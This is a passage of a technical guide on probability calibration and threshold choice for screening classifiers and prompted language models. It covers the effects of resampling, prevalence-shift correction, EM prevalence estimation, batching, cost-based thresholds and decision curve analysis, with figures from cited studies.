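Teams that train their own screening model often balance the data first, so that it contains as many positives as negatives. Undersampling throws away negatives, and oversampling repeats positives. SMOTE, a popular method from 2002, creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones.

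Training on balanced data changes the prevalence the model learns. At 1% prevalence the starting odds are 1 to 99, but in balanced data they are 1 to 1, so the model gives odds that are 99 times too high. A record with a true 1% chance of being positive gets a score of 0.5, and a flag with a likelihood ratio of 18, as in the running example, appears to be right 95% of the time when the true figure is 15%.

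Earlier work had suggested this effect, and van den Goorbergh and colleagues demonstrated it systematically for logistic regression. They simulated 24 scenarios with 2,000 training sets each and tested every model on 100,000 new cases. Balancing never raised the median AUROC above that of models trained on the original data, but it made the scores much too high. The formula predicts a calibration intercept of −4.6 at 1% prevalence, −2.2 at 10% and −0.8 at 30%, and the simulated medians were at or below −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7. Without balancing, the medians were close to zero.

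People balance their data because a model trained on rare positives seems to find no positives at all. In the simulations at 1% prevalence, models trained on unbalanced data had a median sensitivity of zero at a threshold of 0.5. But few records have a 50% chance of being positive when only 1% are, so 0.5 was the wrong threshold. Lowering it gave a similar trade-off between sensitivity and specificity to balancing the data, without distorting the probabilities.

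Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested whether this holds for real patients and other kinds of model. They used ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and eight types of model, including gradient boosting, neural networks and a model pretrained on tables. On the typical task, undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE changed AUROC by 0.01 or less, usually for the worse. The Brier score typically rose by 0.029 to 0.080. In one task, they trained a gradient-boosting model to find undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of participants had. With oversampling, its AUROC stayed at 0.83, but its Brier score rose from 0.027 to 0.162. Its calibration intercept went from −0.20 to −3.27, a shift of −3.07, compared with the −3.2 that the formula predicts.

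The one exception was a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, but AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19 and the Brier score rose sevenfold. Andersen and colleagues tried only a full 1-to-1 balance, so milder rebalancing may do less damage.

Researchers disagree about whether recalibration can undo the harm from resampling. In the simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, refitting just the intercept on the original data brought the calibration intercept back to nearly zero, but this doesn't correct the slope, which SMOTE in particular pushed below 1. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that Platt scaling cut the ECE of models trained with SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, below the 0.052 of models trained on the original data. But only one of the five datasets had less than 20% positives.

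That dataset had 34 positives among 2,417 records. Undersampling raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small training set of about 50 records, because another balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. However, that sample also had an artificial prevalence of 50%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sample size from that of prevalence. After SMOTE, isotonic regression brought ECE down to 0.006, but it must have fitted its curve to about eight positives, and a constant score would have done at least as well.

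Liu also tried a formula that adjusts for the false prevalence. It corrects the scores after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial positives differ from real ones as well as raising the prevalence. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration didn't always repair the damage either. Intharah's team also examined 71 empirical studies of methods for imbalanced data, most of which proposed a new method, and none reported a calibration measure. In the team's own tests, SMOTE worsened the Brier score in 470 of 636 combinations of dataset and model.

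Training on data that hasn't been rebalanced doesn't guarantee good probabilities. In simulations with 1,000 cases and 500 features, *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) found that a linear classifier's probabilities became more inflated as positives became rarer. A team with few positives should therefore check calibration regardless of how it trained its model.

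Balancing can still help with classification, especially for text. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to find sentences that describe side effects of drugs. Oversampling raised its F1 from 0.743 to 0.780, with the threshold tuned both with and without oversampling. AUPRC fell slightly, from 0.800 to 0.783, and they didn't measure calibration. A team that oversamples to get a higher F1 should treat the model's scores only as a ranking until it has recalibrated them on records with the real prevalence.

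## What happens to scores when prevalence changes?

A calibrated score is accurate only at the prevalence used to calibrate it. Suppose a model is calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and 80% of the records it scores at 0.80 are positive. In a collection where 1% of records are positive, only about 4% of the records with that score will be positive. The model and the kinds of positive and negative records are the same, but there are far more negatives, and some of them also score 0.80.

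### Correcting a score for a new prevalence

Prevalence shift, also called label shift, is a change in the share of positives while positives and negatives each look the same as before. Under that assumption, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction. For a record x and a prevalence π,

odds that x is positive = π / (1 − π) × P(x | positive) / P(x | negative)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, here for a single record instead of a flag. It doesn't depend on prevalence, so it cancels out when we divide the odds at a new prevalence π₁ by the odds at the old prevalence π₀. This leaves

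new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. If prevalence falls from 50%, as in a balanced set, to 1%, the prevalence odds fall from 1 to 1/99. The new odds are therefore 4/99, and the new probability is 4/103, or 3.9%. The table gives the same conversion for other scores.

| Score calibrated on a balanced set | Chance of being positive at 1% prevalence | At 0.1% prevalence |
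|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 16.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 50.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91.0% | 50.0% |

The correction keeps the records in the same order, so a team that reads the top 3,000 can skip it. It matters to anyone who reads a score as a probability or compares it with a threshold (moving the threshold by the same factor has the same effect). In log-odds, going from 50% to 1% prevalence subtracts 4.6 from every score. Training on balanced data inflates the scores by the same amount, as simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that developers often train medical scores on data that is more balanced than the data seen in use, so the correction should be routine in medicine.

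Correcting scores for a lower prevalence also magnifies small errors near the top of the scale. A service that rounds to two decimals reports 0.99 for anything between 0.985 and 0.995. If the scores were calibrated at 50% prevalence, then at 1% prevalence 0.985 corresponds to a probability of 40% and 0.995 to 67%.

### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

The formula needs the new prevalence, which a team often doesn't know. The team can estimate it by labelling a random sample, or from the scores alone with the method in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002). The method is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting a model when some of the data is missing, in this case the true labels.

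EM starts with the old prevalence as its estimate of the new one. It uses that estimate to correct every score in the new collection, then averages the corrected scores. The average is the share of positives the corrected scores imply, and it becomes the next estimate. EM repeats both steps, correcting the original scores each time, until the estimate stops changing.

In the running example, perfect calibration on a balanced set would turn the four scores into 0.984, 0.882, 0.318 and 0.036. The average score across the 100,000 records would then be 12.9%, about 13 times the true prevalence. Later rounds of EM lower the estimate to 5.1%, 3.0%, 2.1% and 1.7%, and it reaches 1.0% after about 15 rounds.

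EM is less accurate on real scores. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 artificial cases of each class and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with different prevalences. When 10% of the cases were positive, EM estimated 14.7% on average. Correcting the scores with EM still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true prevalence would have given. But 10% was the lowest prevalence they tried. If EM also overestimated by 4.7 percentage points at 1% prevalence, the estimate would be 5.7%, and the corrected value of a 0.80 score would be 19% instead of 3.9%.

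They also propose a statistical test of whether the prevalence has changed, which compares how well the old and new estimates explain the collection. It detected a change in every run where the prevalence had changed and in none where it was still 50%. Correcting the scores when nothing had changed made accuracy slightly worse, so they recommend running the test first.

EM became the standard method, but *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment* (Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani, 2020) later found limits to it in tests on a large text collection with several kinds of classifier. EM improved the probabilities only when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated, and otherwise it often made them worse. Screening has only two classes, so the main concern is calibration. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental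 Prior Update* (2026) reports a newer method that consistently beat EM on two collections of small images, which is encouraging but weak evidence about how it would perform on rare cases in text.

### What a prompted model has in place of a training prevalence

For a classifier trained on labelled records, the obvious value for the old prevalence, π₀, is the share of positives in its training data. A language model that gets its instructions in a prompt has no training data for the task, so there is no such value to put in the formula.

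Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, instead run the model on unlabelled texts from the task and average the probabilities it gives to each class. This average, now often called the implicit prior, is the prevalence that the model's scores imply. In the formula, they use it as the old prevalence and the share they expect for each class as the new one.

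The original scores in the running example have an implicit prior of 11.3%. The table shows what happens when a team knows the real prevalence is 1%.

| Original score | After one correction | After repeated correction | True share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 27% | 37.7% |
| 0.85 | 31% | 10% | 7.0% |
| 0.15 | 1.4% | 0.35% | 0.47% |
| 0.05 | 0.41% | 0.10% | 0.04% |

After one correction, the scores still predict about 2,800 positives, because the formula is exact only for calibrated scores. Estienne and colleagues therefore also describe a version that repeats the correction until the average score equals the expected prevalence. This is the same as fitting only the constant a in Platt scaling, with b fixed at 1, and it needs no labelled records. In their experiments, a few dozen unlabelled texts were enough, and the results were similar to calibration with labels. They tested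 this on GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, and mostly on classes of similar size.

The method still depends on knowing the real prevalence. For users who have no estimate of it, Estienne and colleagues offer a variant that assumes all classes are equally common. In the running example, this would raise scores that are already far too high.

EM can also start from the implicit prior, but it can then correct only for changes in prevalence since that prior was measured, not for scores that were too high from the start. On the collection used to measure the prior, the average score already equals it, at 11.3%, so EM leaves the scores unchanged.

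### Typed decision models under simulated shifts

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested how much this matters for current models. They compared three typed decision models, including Jev, with classifiers trained on labelled data. The best of these classifiers was DeBERTa-v3-large, an older and much smaller language model. The five datasets covered requests to virtual assistants (two sets), sentiment in financial news, hate speech, and types of question. To simulate a shift, they drew new class frequencies at random around the original ones and resampled the test set to match. Their 35 statistical tests, fixed in advance, used 50 such draws of moderate size.

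Moderate shifts in prevalence did little extra harm to Jev. Its calibration error grew significantly more than DeBERTa's only on financial sentiment, by 1.7 percentage points. Over 2,000 draws, the average difference was 0.4 points on that dataset and at most one point on any dataset. The errors that existed before any shift were much larger. When each model decided only the 80% of financial sentences it was most confident about, Jev was wrong on 20.5% of them and DeBERTa on 7.9%. The shifts raised Jev's figure to 20.9% on average.

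Some cases were much worse than the average, though. One simulated shift raised Jev's error rate on its confident hate speech answers by 22 points. With more extreme shifts, Jev's calibration error grew more than DeBERTa's on all five datasets. On question types, for example, it grew by 2.4 points, compared with 0.4 for DeBERTa.

EM with the implicit prior helped most where calibration was worst. It cut Jev's calibration error under shift by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, and made no significant difference elsewhere. Recalibrating on labelled data before running EM helped far more. On hate speech, Jev's average error under shift was 0.271 without correction, 0.254 after EM alone, and 0.071 when Iqbal and colleagues first recalibrated the model with a multi-class relative of Platt scaling.

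Starting EM from the true class frequencies gave a larger error than leaving the scores uncorrected. On financial sentiment, Jev's error was 0.107 without correction, 0.089 with the implicit prior and 0.172 with the true one. The true prior does worse because Jev is biased against the "neutral" class, giving it an average probability of 41% although 59.5% of the sentences are neutral. When EM starts from 59.5%, the lower average leads it to estimate that neutral sentences have become rarer, so it lowers their probabilities further.

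EM also can't raise a probability of exactly zero, because it only multiplies. Iqbal and colleagues found that Jev gave the correct option a probability of zero in 0.4% to 7% of their test cases, although an earlier count had found no zeros in 2.4 million of Jev's answers.

The study has two important gaps for screening. It measured only top-label calibration, not calibration for a rare class, and none of its tasks was a yes-or-no question with very few positives.

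A team with labels could also train its own classifier. DeBERTa needed 100 to 250 labelled examples to overtake Jev on hate speech. It needed 2,500 to 5,000 on one set of assistant requests and never clearly overtook Jev on the other.

### Can a team just tell the model how rare positives are?

Writing "about 1% of these papers are relevant" in the prompt would be much simpler. Hida and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini on five software engineering reviews in which 2.9% to 53% of the papers were relevant. Each model screened every paper with and without a sentence giving the review's true inclusion rate.

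Telling the models the true rate made little difference. When they screened one paper at a time, it changed 0.9% to 2.3% of Llama's decisions and 0.5% to 6.3% of GPT-5 mini's, and neither model's F2 clearly changed. When they screened 20 papers at a time, it changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions. In practice a team would have only an estimate of the rate, which is unlikely to work better.

A yes-or-no answer changes only when the model's score crosses its cut-off. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, examined the probabilities behind the answers. Six open models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and the prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by AI. By the correction formula, the log-odds should differ by 2.77 between the two prompts. Before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, the models' log-odds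 shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. The shift also depended on wording, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 in Gemma 3 4B when the prompt mentioned the human share first.

If the same proportions held for a drop from 50% to 1%, a score of 0.80 could end up anywhere from 75% to almost zero, when the correct value is 3.9%. The formula gives the correct value in one line of code, so the prevalence belongs in the formula rather than the prompt.

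### Several records in one call

Hida and colleagues found that putting 20 papers in one call changed far more decisions than stating the prevalence did. Compared with one paper per call, it changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama's decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5 mini's. They ran each condition only once, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

The direction of the batching effect depended on prevalence, at least for Llama. In the four reviews where fewer than 20% of papers were relevant, Llama included more papers when screening in batches, by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the one review where 53% were relevant, it included 25.3 points fewer. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards including a moderate share of each batch, although the experiment can't confirm this.

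This tendency would produce many false flags when cases are rare. At 1% prevalence, 82% of random batches of 20 contain no positives. A model that flagged one record in every batch would raise 5,000 flags in the running example, at least 4,000 of them false.

A summary measure can hide new false positives. In the review where 3.5% of papers were relevant, batching raised Llama's F2 from 0.37 to 0.46, but only 29 of the 101 papers that moved from "exclude" to "include" were relevant. F2 improved because it favours recall. A reviewer may well want that too, but would also have to read the 72 irrelevant papers.

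Other researchers are more positive about batching, mainly because it is cheap. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight models label 3,962 tweets. Six stayed within two points of their one-at-a-time accuracy with up to 100 tweets per prompt, which cut costs by over 80%. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that some larger batch was more accurate than one text per call in more than half of the prompt designs it tried with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, though accuracy fell markedly at 1,000 texts.

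These results don't contradict Hida and colleagues. In Pipal and colleagues' yes-or-no task, 59% of the tweets were positive. Accuracy can also stay the same while many individual decisions flip in both directions. Pipal and colleagues suggest that seeing many tweets together may help a model judge the boundaries between topics, but a batch of 20 records gives it very little information about a class that makes up 1% of records.

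Batching also makes a record's result depend on the other records in the same call. A team that batches should therefore set its threshold on batches of the size it will use and run a sample of records one at a time for comparison, as Hida and colleagues advise.

### When the positives or negatives change too

The correction formula fails if anything but prevalence changes. Flores and colleagues explain when it is plausible to assume that only prevalence changes. If the condition causes the features the model sees, as a disease causes symptoms, sick people should have much the same symptoms whether the disease is common or rare. If the features come first, as when a model predicts a future event from risk factors, there is no reason to expect the features of positive cases to stay the same.

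The mix of cases can change along with prevalence, even for a disease. A clinic that starts to screen people who feel well will find milder cases, whose records look more like those of healthy people. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes dividing each class into subclasses, such as mild and severe cases, and estimating from unlabelled data how the share of each has changed. This method can handle a new mix of known subclasses but not a previously unseen kind of case.

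The way a team picked its training records can also break the assumption. Many screening tools use active learning, in which the model selects the records that people label next. Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022), in *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm*, found that EM failed to improve the probabilities of classifiers trained this way. They attribute this to the selection, which makes the labelled records in each class unlike the unlabelled ones, rather than to the size of the change in prevalence.

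Sometimes the definition of a positive case changes. Iqbal and colleagues tested Nimble-9B, a general model with extra training on artificial decisions. That training made it much worse at financial sentiment, and it labelled 285 of 565 neutral sentences as positive, compared with 159 for the original model. This may be because the people who labelled the test sentences judged them from an investor's point of view, while the artificial examples reflected a different idea of good news. A prevalence correction can't fix a disagreement about what counts as positive.

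Negatives that are harder to classify are perhaps the most common problem at scale. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) discusses programs that search the web for texts in rare languages. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, a search of 100 billion documents returns 10 million false positives and about 9,900 real texts. Some false positives are in related languages that the program never learned to recognise, so no test set drawn from its known languages would include them.

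A small change of this kind is enough to make EM's estimates wrong. In the running example, 1% of the negatives get the top score. If a new collection has the same 1% prevalence but 2% of its negatives get that score, EM attributes the extra high scores to positives and estimates a prevalence of 2.5%. It then gives the records in the top group a 60% chance of being positive, when only 23% of them are. The test for a change in prevalence wouldn't catch the mistake, because it makes the same assumption as EM. A team could catch it by labeling 30 random records from the top group, where it would expect 18 positives and find about 7.

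## Where should the threshold be set?

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, so accurate probabilities alone don't settle which records to flag. A 7% chance that a paper is relevant may justify 89 seconds of reading, but the same chance that a message breaks the rules doesn't justify banning its author.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

Suppose that a false flag costs F, a miss costs M, and a record has a probability p of being positive. Leaving the record unflagged costs p × M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × F. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

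p > F / (F + M)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule in a more general form. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a team can set the cost of a false flag to 1 and decide how many false flags are as bad as one miss. The costs don't have to be in money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples.

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false flag, a record is worth flagging when its probability of being positive is above 1/21, or 4.8%. In the running example, 37.7% of the records with the top score are positive, as are 7.0% of those with the next score, so both groups are worth flagging. The third group, at 0.47%, isn't. Flagging the top two groups produces 4,950 false flags and 100 misses, which together are as bad as 6,950 false flags. Flagging only the top group would be as bad as 8,990 false flags, and flagging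 nothing would be as bad as 20,000.

The rule requires calibrated probabilities. The lowest original score in the running example is 0.05, so a team that applied a 4.8% threshold to the original scores would flag all 100,000 records. If the team had calibrated the scores on a balanced set, the odds correction would change the 4.8% threshold to 0.83 at 1% prevalence and 0.98 at 0.1% prevalence. At the lower prevalence, only the top group would still be worth reading.

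The formula treats a true flag as free, although someone has to read that record too. If handling a true flag costs T, the threshold becomes

p > F / (F + M − T)

When every record takes the same time to read, T equals F, and the threshold rises only from 4.8% to 5.0%. It rises more when a true flag leads to a long follow-up. If T is ten times F, the threshold is 9.1%. If T is as large as the loss from a miss, no record is worth flagging.

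Elkan advises measuring every outcome from the same starting point, which here is an unread record. Reading a negative loses 1 and reading a positive gains 20 − 1 = 19, so the threshold is again 1/(1 + 19) = 5.0%. If all records take equally long to read, the threshold is therefore one divided by the number of records the team would read to find one more positive. At 89 seconds a record, a team that would read 20 records is willing to spend about half an hour per positive.

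Costs can also differ from record to record. In Elkan's example of a bank that checks credit card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer, approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should then refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%, so it will refuse some large payments that are probably legitimate.

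### Why 0.5 and the best F1 seldom match the costs

A threshold of 0.5 follows from the cost rule only if a miss and a false flag are equally bad. Measuring classifiers by accuracy makes the same assumption. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, and AUROC was the most common at the third, a health conference. In the running example, no group of records reaches a 50% chance of being positive, so a threshold of 0.5 on calibrated scores would miss all 1,000 positives.

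Many teams instead pick the threshold with the highest F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that for calibrated scores this threshold is half the highest F1 the model can reach, so it never exceeds 0.5. In the running example, flagging only the top group gives the best F1, 0.46, so the F1 threshold is 0.23. By the cost rule, that threshold suits a team for whom a miss is as bad as 3.3 false flags. Compared with the 20-to-1 choice, it misses 300 more positives and avoids 3,960 false flags. Flagging only the top group also gives the best F2 here, even though F2 favours recall.

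F1 gives more weight to a miss when the model is worse, although a missed case does the same harm whichever model missed it. A miss counts as much as 1.2 false flags when the model's best F1 is 0.9, and as much as 19 when it is 0.1.

The F1 threshold also depends on the other records in the collection. Lipton and colleagues describe a record with a 10% chance of being positive. It is flagged if it is the most likely positive in its batch, but not if every other record has a 50% chance, because the threshold is then about 33%. If a model can't tell positives from negatives at all, flagging everything gives the best F1. They warn that this can happen in practice when a model chooses among thousands of subject labels for medical papers, because tuning for F1 makes it apply a rare label often if it has no useful evidence for that label.

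### Targets, caps and reading queues

Teams can also choose a threshold without deciding how many false flags a miss is worth. They may fix a minimum sensitivity, a maximum false positive rate, or the number of records that people will read. The table applies each approach to the running example and shows the total loss if one miss is as bad as 20 false flags.

| Rule | Records flagged | Positives found | False flags | Total cost |
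|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule, 20 to 1 | 5,850 | 900 | 4,950 | 6,950 |
| Read 3,000 records | 3,000 | about 700 | about 2,300 | about 8,300 |
| Best F1 | 1,590 | 600 | 990 | 8,990 |
| False positive rate of at most 1% | 1,590 | 600 | 990 | 8,990 |
| Calibrated probability of at least 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Sensitivity of at least 95% | 20,770 | 970 | 19,800 | 20,400 |

A target sensitivity suits work where an outside standard sets how much a team may miss, as in many systematic reviews. But meeting the target can add a great many false flags. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 97%, the next level available with these scores, finds 70 more positives but adds 14,850 false flags, or 212 for each extra positive. If one missed positive counts as much as 20 false flags, the result is slightly worse than not screening at all.

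A cap on the false positive rate suits tasks where a false flag hurts someone outside the team, such as a user whose harmless request an AI assistant refuses. A cap is easier to set than a target sensitivity because it requires only negative examples. At 1% prevalence, a team can use an unlabelled sample, since the share of records the model flags differs from the false positive rate by at most one percentage point. That difference is small enough for a cap of 5% but too large for a cap of 0.1%. However, a cap does not account for how many positives the model catches. A small change in the cap can greatly change that number, as Ovalle and colleagues found with harmful requests.

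When the number of readers is fixed, the natural rule is to read from the top of the list until time runs out. This needs only a good ranking, not calibrated scores. For this situation, Flores and colleagues recommend comparing models by precision or recall among the top K records, where K is the number of records that people can handle. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, by Singh, Shah and Vickers, shows how to calculate the benefit a model can still deliver under such a limit. One of its examples is a hypothetical model for admission to an intensive care unit with only three free beds.

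On a quiet day, a team working through a reading queue would read records that aren't worth the time, so it should stop when the calibrated probability falls below the cost threshold. If time runs out first, the team can use the next record's probability to judge whether adding readers would be worthwhile. In the running example, a team that stops after 3,000 records leaves thousands unread, each with a 7% chance of being positive. At a cost ratio of 20 to 1, those records would be worth reading. A team can also set two thresholds and have a person review the doubtful records between them.

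### Net benefit and the decision curve

Net benefit measures how much a model helps at a given threshold, counted in true positives. Vickers and Elkin introduced it, with a graph called the decision curve, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), where they compared models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles. With t for the threshold probability and N for the number of records,

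net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor is the number of true positives that one false flag cancels out. By the cost rule, this is F / M, which is 1/20 at a threshold of 1/21. In the running example, the 4,950 false flags cancel out about 250 of the 900 true flags, leaving about 650. The model is as useful as one that finds 650 of the 1,000 positives with no false flags.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold and compares the model with two policies, acting on every case and acting on none. Acting on none always has a net benefit of zero. The table gives points on the curves for the running example, in true positives per 100,000 records. Each group's calibrated score is its true share of positives.

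| Threshold | False flags worth one true flag | Calibrated scores | Original scores | Read everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 950 | 900 | 900 |
| 1% | 99 | 850 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.8% | 20 | 650 | −3,950 | −3,950 |
| 10% | 9 | 490 | −1,230 | −10,000 |
| 25% | 3 | 270 | −750 | −32,000 |

Both sets of scores rank the records in the same order, but at thresholds of 4.8% and above, a team that treated the original scores as accurate probabilities would do worse than a team that read no records.

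Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain the method with a hypothetical group of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer, one in ten of whom has an aggressive cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, a prediction model with an AUROC of 0.79 saves about 39 biopsies per 100 men compared with biopsying everyone, and 5 compared with a simpler test, without missing more cancers. Only a doctor with a threshold below 2% or 3% should skip the model and send every man for a biopsy. Vickers and colleagues consider such a low threshold hard to justify for prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for skin cancer, where a biopsy is much less risky.

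Under this approach, the best option is the one with the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds. Analysts also subtract any cost or harm of using the model itself. This matters for a test that requires surgery, but makes little difference for a language model that reads text for a fraction of a cent.

### When nobody knows the costs

The usual objection to this approach is that nobody knows how much harm each kind of error does. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of radiotherapy for breast cancer, says that in most applications the gain from a true positive and the loss from a false positive are unknown and impossible to measure. *Decision curve analysis revisited* adds that the ratio of the two is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients.

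Every threshold implies a range of ratios, though, even if the person choosing it refuses to state one. In the running example, each threshold is the best choice for the following values of a miss.

| A miss is worth | Cheapest threshold on the original scores | Records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.7 false flags | Flag nothing | 0 |
| 1.7 to 13 | 0.95 | 1,590 |
| 13 to 212 | 0.85 | 5,850 |
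| 212 to 2,640 | 0.15 | 20,770 |
| More than 2,640 | 0.05 | 100,000 |

A team only needs to agree that missing a relevant paper is worse than flagging 13 irrelevant ones but not as bad as flagging 212. It doesn't need to defend the exact number 20. Vickers and colleagues argue similarly that if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, nobody can use the model to make a decision, and there is no point in evaluating it.

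When the plausible range crosses one of these boundaries, the best choice depends on the costs, and the team should say so. Yang and colleagues, who predicted which students would screen positive for depression, compared settings at four illustrative cost ratios. Their published counts per 1,000 third-year students, about 280 of whom were positive, give these total costs for five settings. XGBoost is a conventional model built from many decision trees.

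| Model and threshold | False flags | Misses | Cost at 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 0.5 | 17 | 205 | 222 | 427 | 1,042 | 2,067 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 0.5 | 129 | 97 | 226 | 323 | 614 | 1,099 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 0.5 | 147 | 78 | 225 | 303 | 537 | 927 |
| Logistic regression, 0.5 | 202 | 60 | 262 | 322 | 502 | 802 |
| XGBoost, 0.174 | 303 | 34 | 337 | 371 | 473 | 643 |

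At a ratio of 1 to 1, three models are practically tied. Gemini has the lowest weighted error at 2 to 1, and XGBoost with the lower threshold has the lowest at 5 to 1 and 10 to 1. The same XGBoost model with a threshold of 0.5 has by far the highest weighted error at 10 to 1, so changing its threshold matters more than replacing it with a language model.

A team still has to justify the range of thresholds it considers. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses thresholds of 5% to 20% for bleeding after tonsil removal, which affects 0.8% to 3.5% of patients. The lower limit is 5% because that exceeds the usual bleeding rate. But the limit should depend on the harm that extra care could do to flagged patients. If that care is only closer observation, a threshold of 2% or 3% could be reasonable.

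The Brier score also averages over different weightings of misses and false flags, but it includes every possible weighting. Flores, Schiff and colleagues show that for calibrated scores it equals the average loss from a model's decisions when every threshold from 0% to 100% counts equally. Half of its weight therefore goes to thresholds above 50%, where a false flag is worse than a miss. If a miss is as bad as 13 to 200 false flags, the relevant thresholds run only from about 0.5% to 7%. Flores and colleagues propose a bounded version of the score that covers such a range.

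### When the prevalence is uncertain

A team may know the relative costs of missed positives and false alarms but not how common positives will be. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues fix the cost ratio and average the net benefit over a range of prevalences that experts consider plausible. At each prevalence, they correct the scores with the odds formula, apply the cost threshold and calculate the net benefit. They weight prevalences evenly in log-odds, so in a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about half the weight falls below one in 1,000. A single formula gives the average in units of true positives.

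Suppose the prevalence in the running example could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%, and a miss is as bad as 20 false flags. The second group of records is then worth reading only if prevalence is above 0.66%. Averaged over the range, flagging the top two groups has a net benefit of about 103 true positives per 100,000 records, while flagging only the top group has about 185. A team that could adjust its threshold to the true prevalence would get about 194. So flagging both groups, which is best at 1%, is a poor choice for a team that isn't sure of the prevalence, and learning the exact prevalence would add little to the benefit of flagging only the top group.

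By the same reasoning, a team needs only limited calibration. If prevalence and costs are both known, the probabilities only have to be on the correct side of the threshold. Records scored above 4.8% must have more than a 4.8% chance of being positive, and records scored below it must have less. If prevalence may vary from 0.1% to 1%, the matching threshold on a score calibrated on a balanced set varies from 0.98 to 0.83, and the scores need to be accurate within that range. A record scored 0.30 that should have scored 0.20 would not be flagged either way.

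Flores and colleagues illustrate the method with predictions of death in intensive care. The model had a higher AUROC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but it was badly calibrated for the African American patients. Their measure expresses the gain from better ranking and the loss from poor calibration in the same units, so a hospital can compare them. The data included too few African American patients for firm conclusions about the model itself. The method requires a fixed cost ratio, and also averaging over uncertain costs leads to formulas that Flores and colleagues consider hard to interpret.

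### Do tuned thresholds work on new data?

The best threshold can differ greatly between collections, even with the same model and nearly the same prompt. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025) asked three small models to rate papers from 0 to 100 for inclusion in three finished medical reviews. For each combination of model and review, they found the cut-off that brought sensitivity and specificity jointly closest to 100%.

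| Model | Vaccine literacy (1,757 papers) | Resistant bacteria (21,116 papers) | Vitamins and COVID-19 (7,693 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 35.7 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 97 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75 | 55 | 35 |

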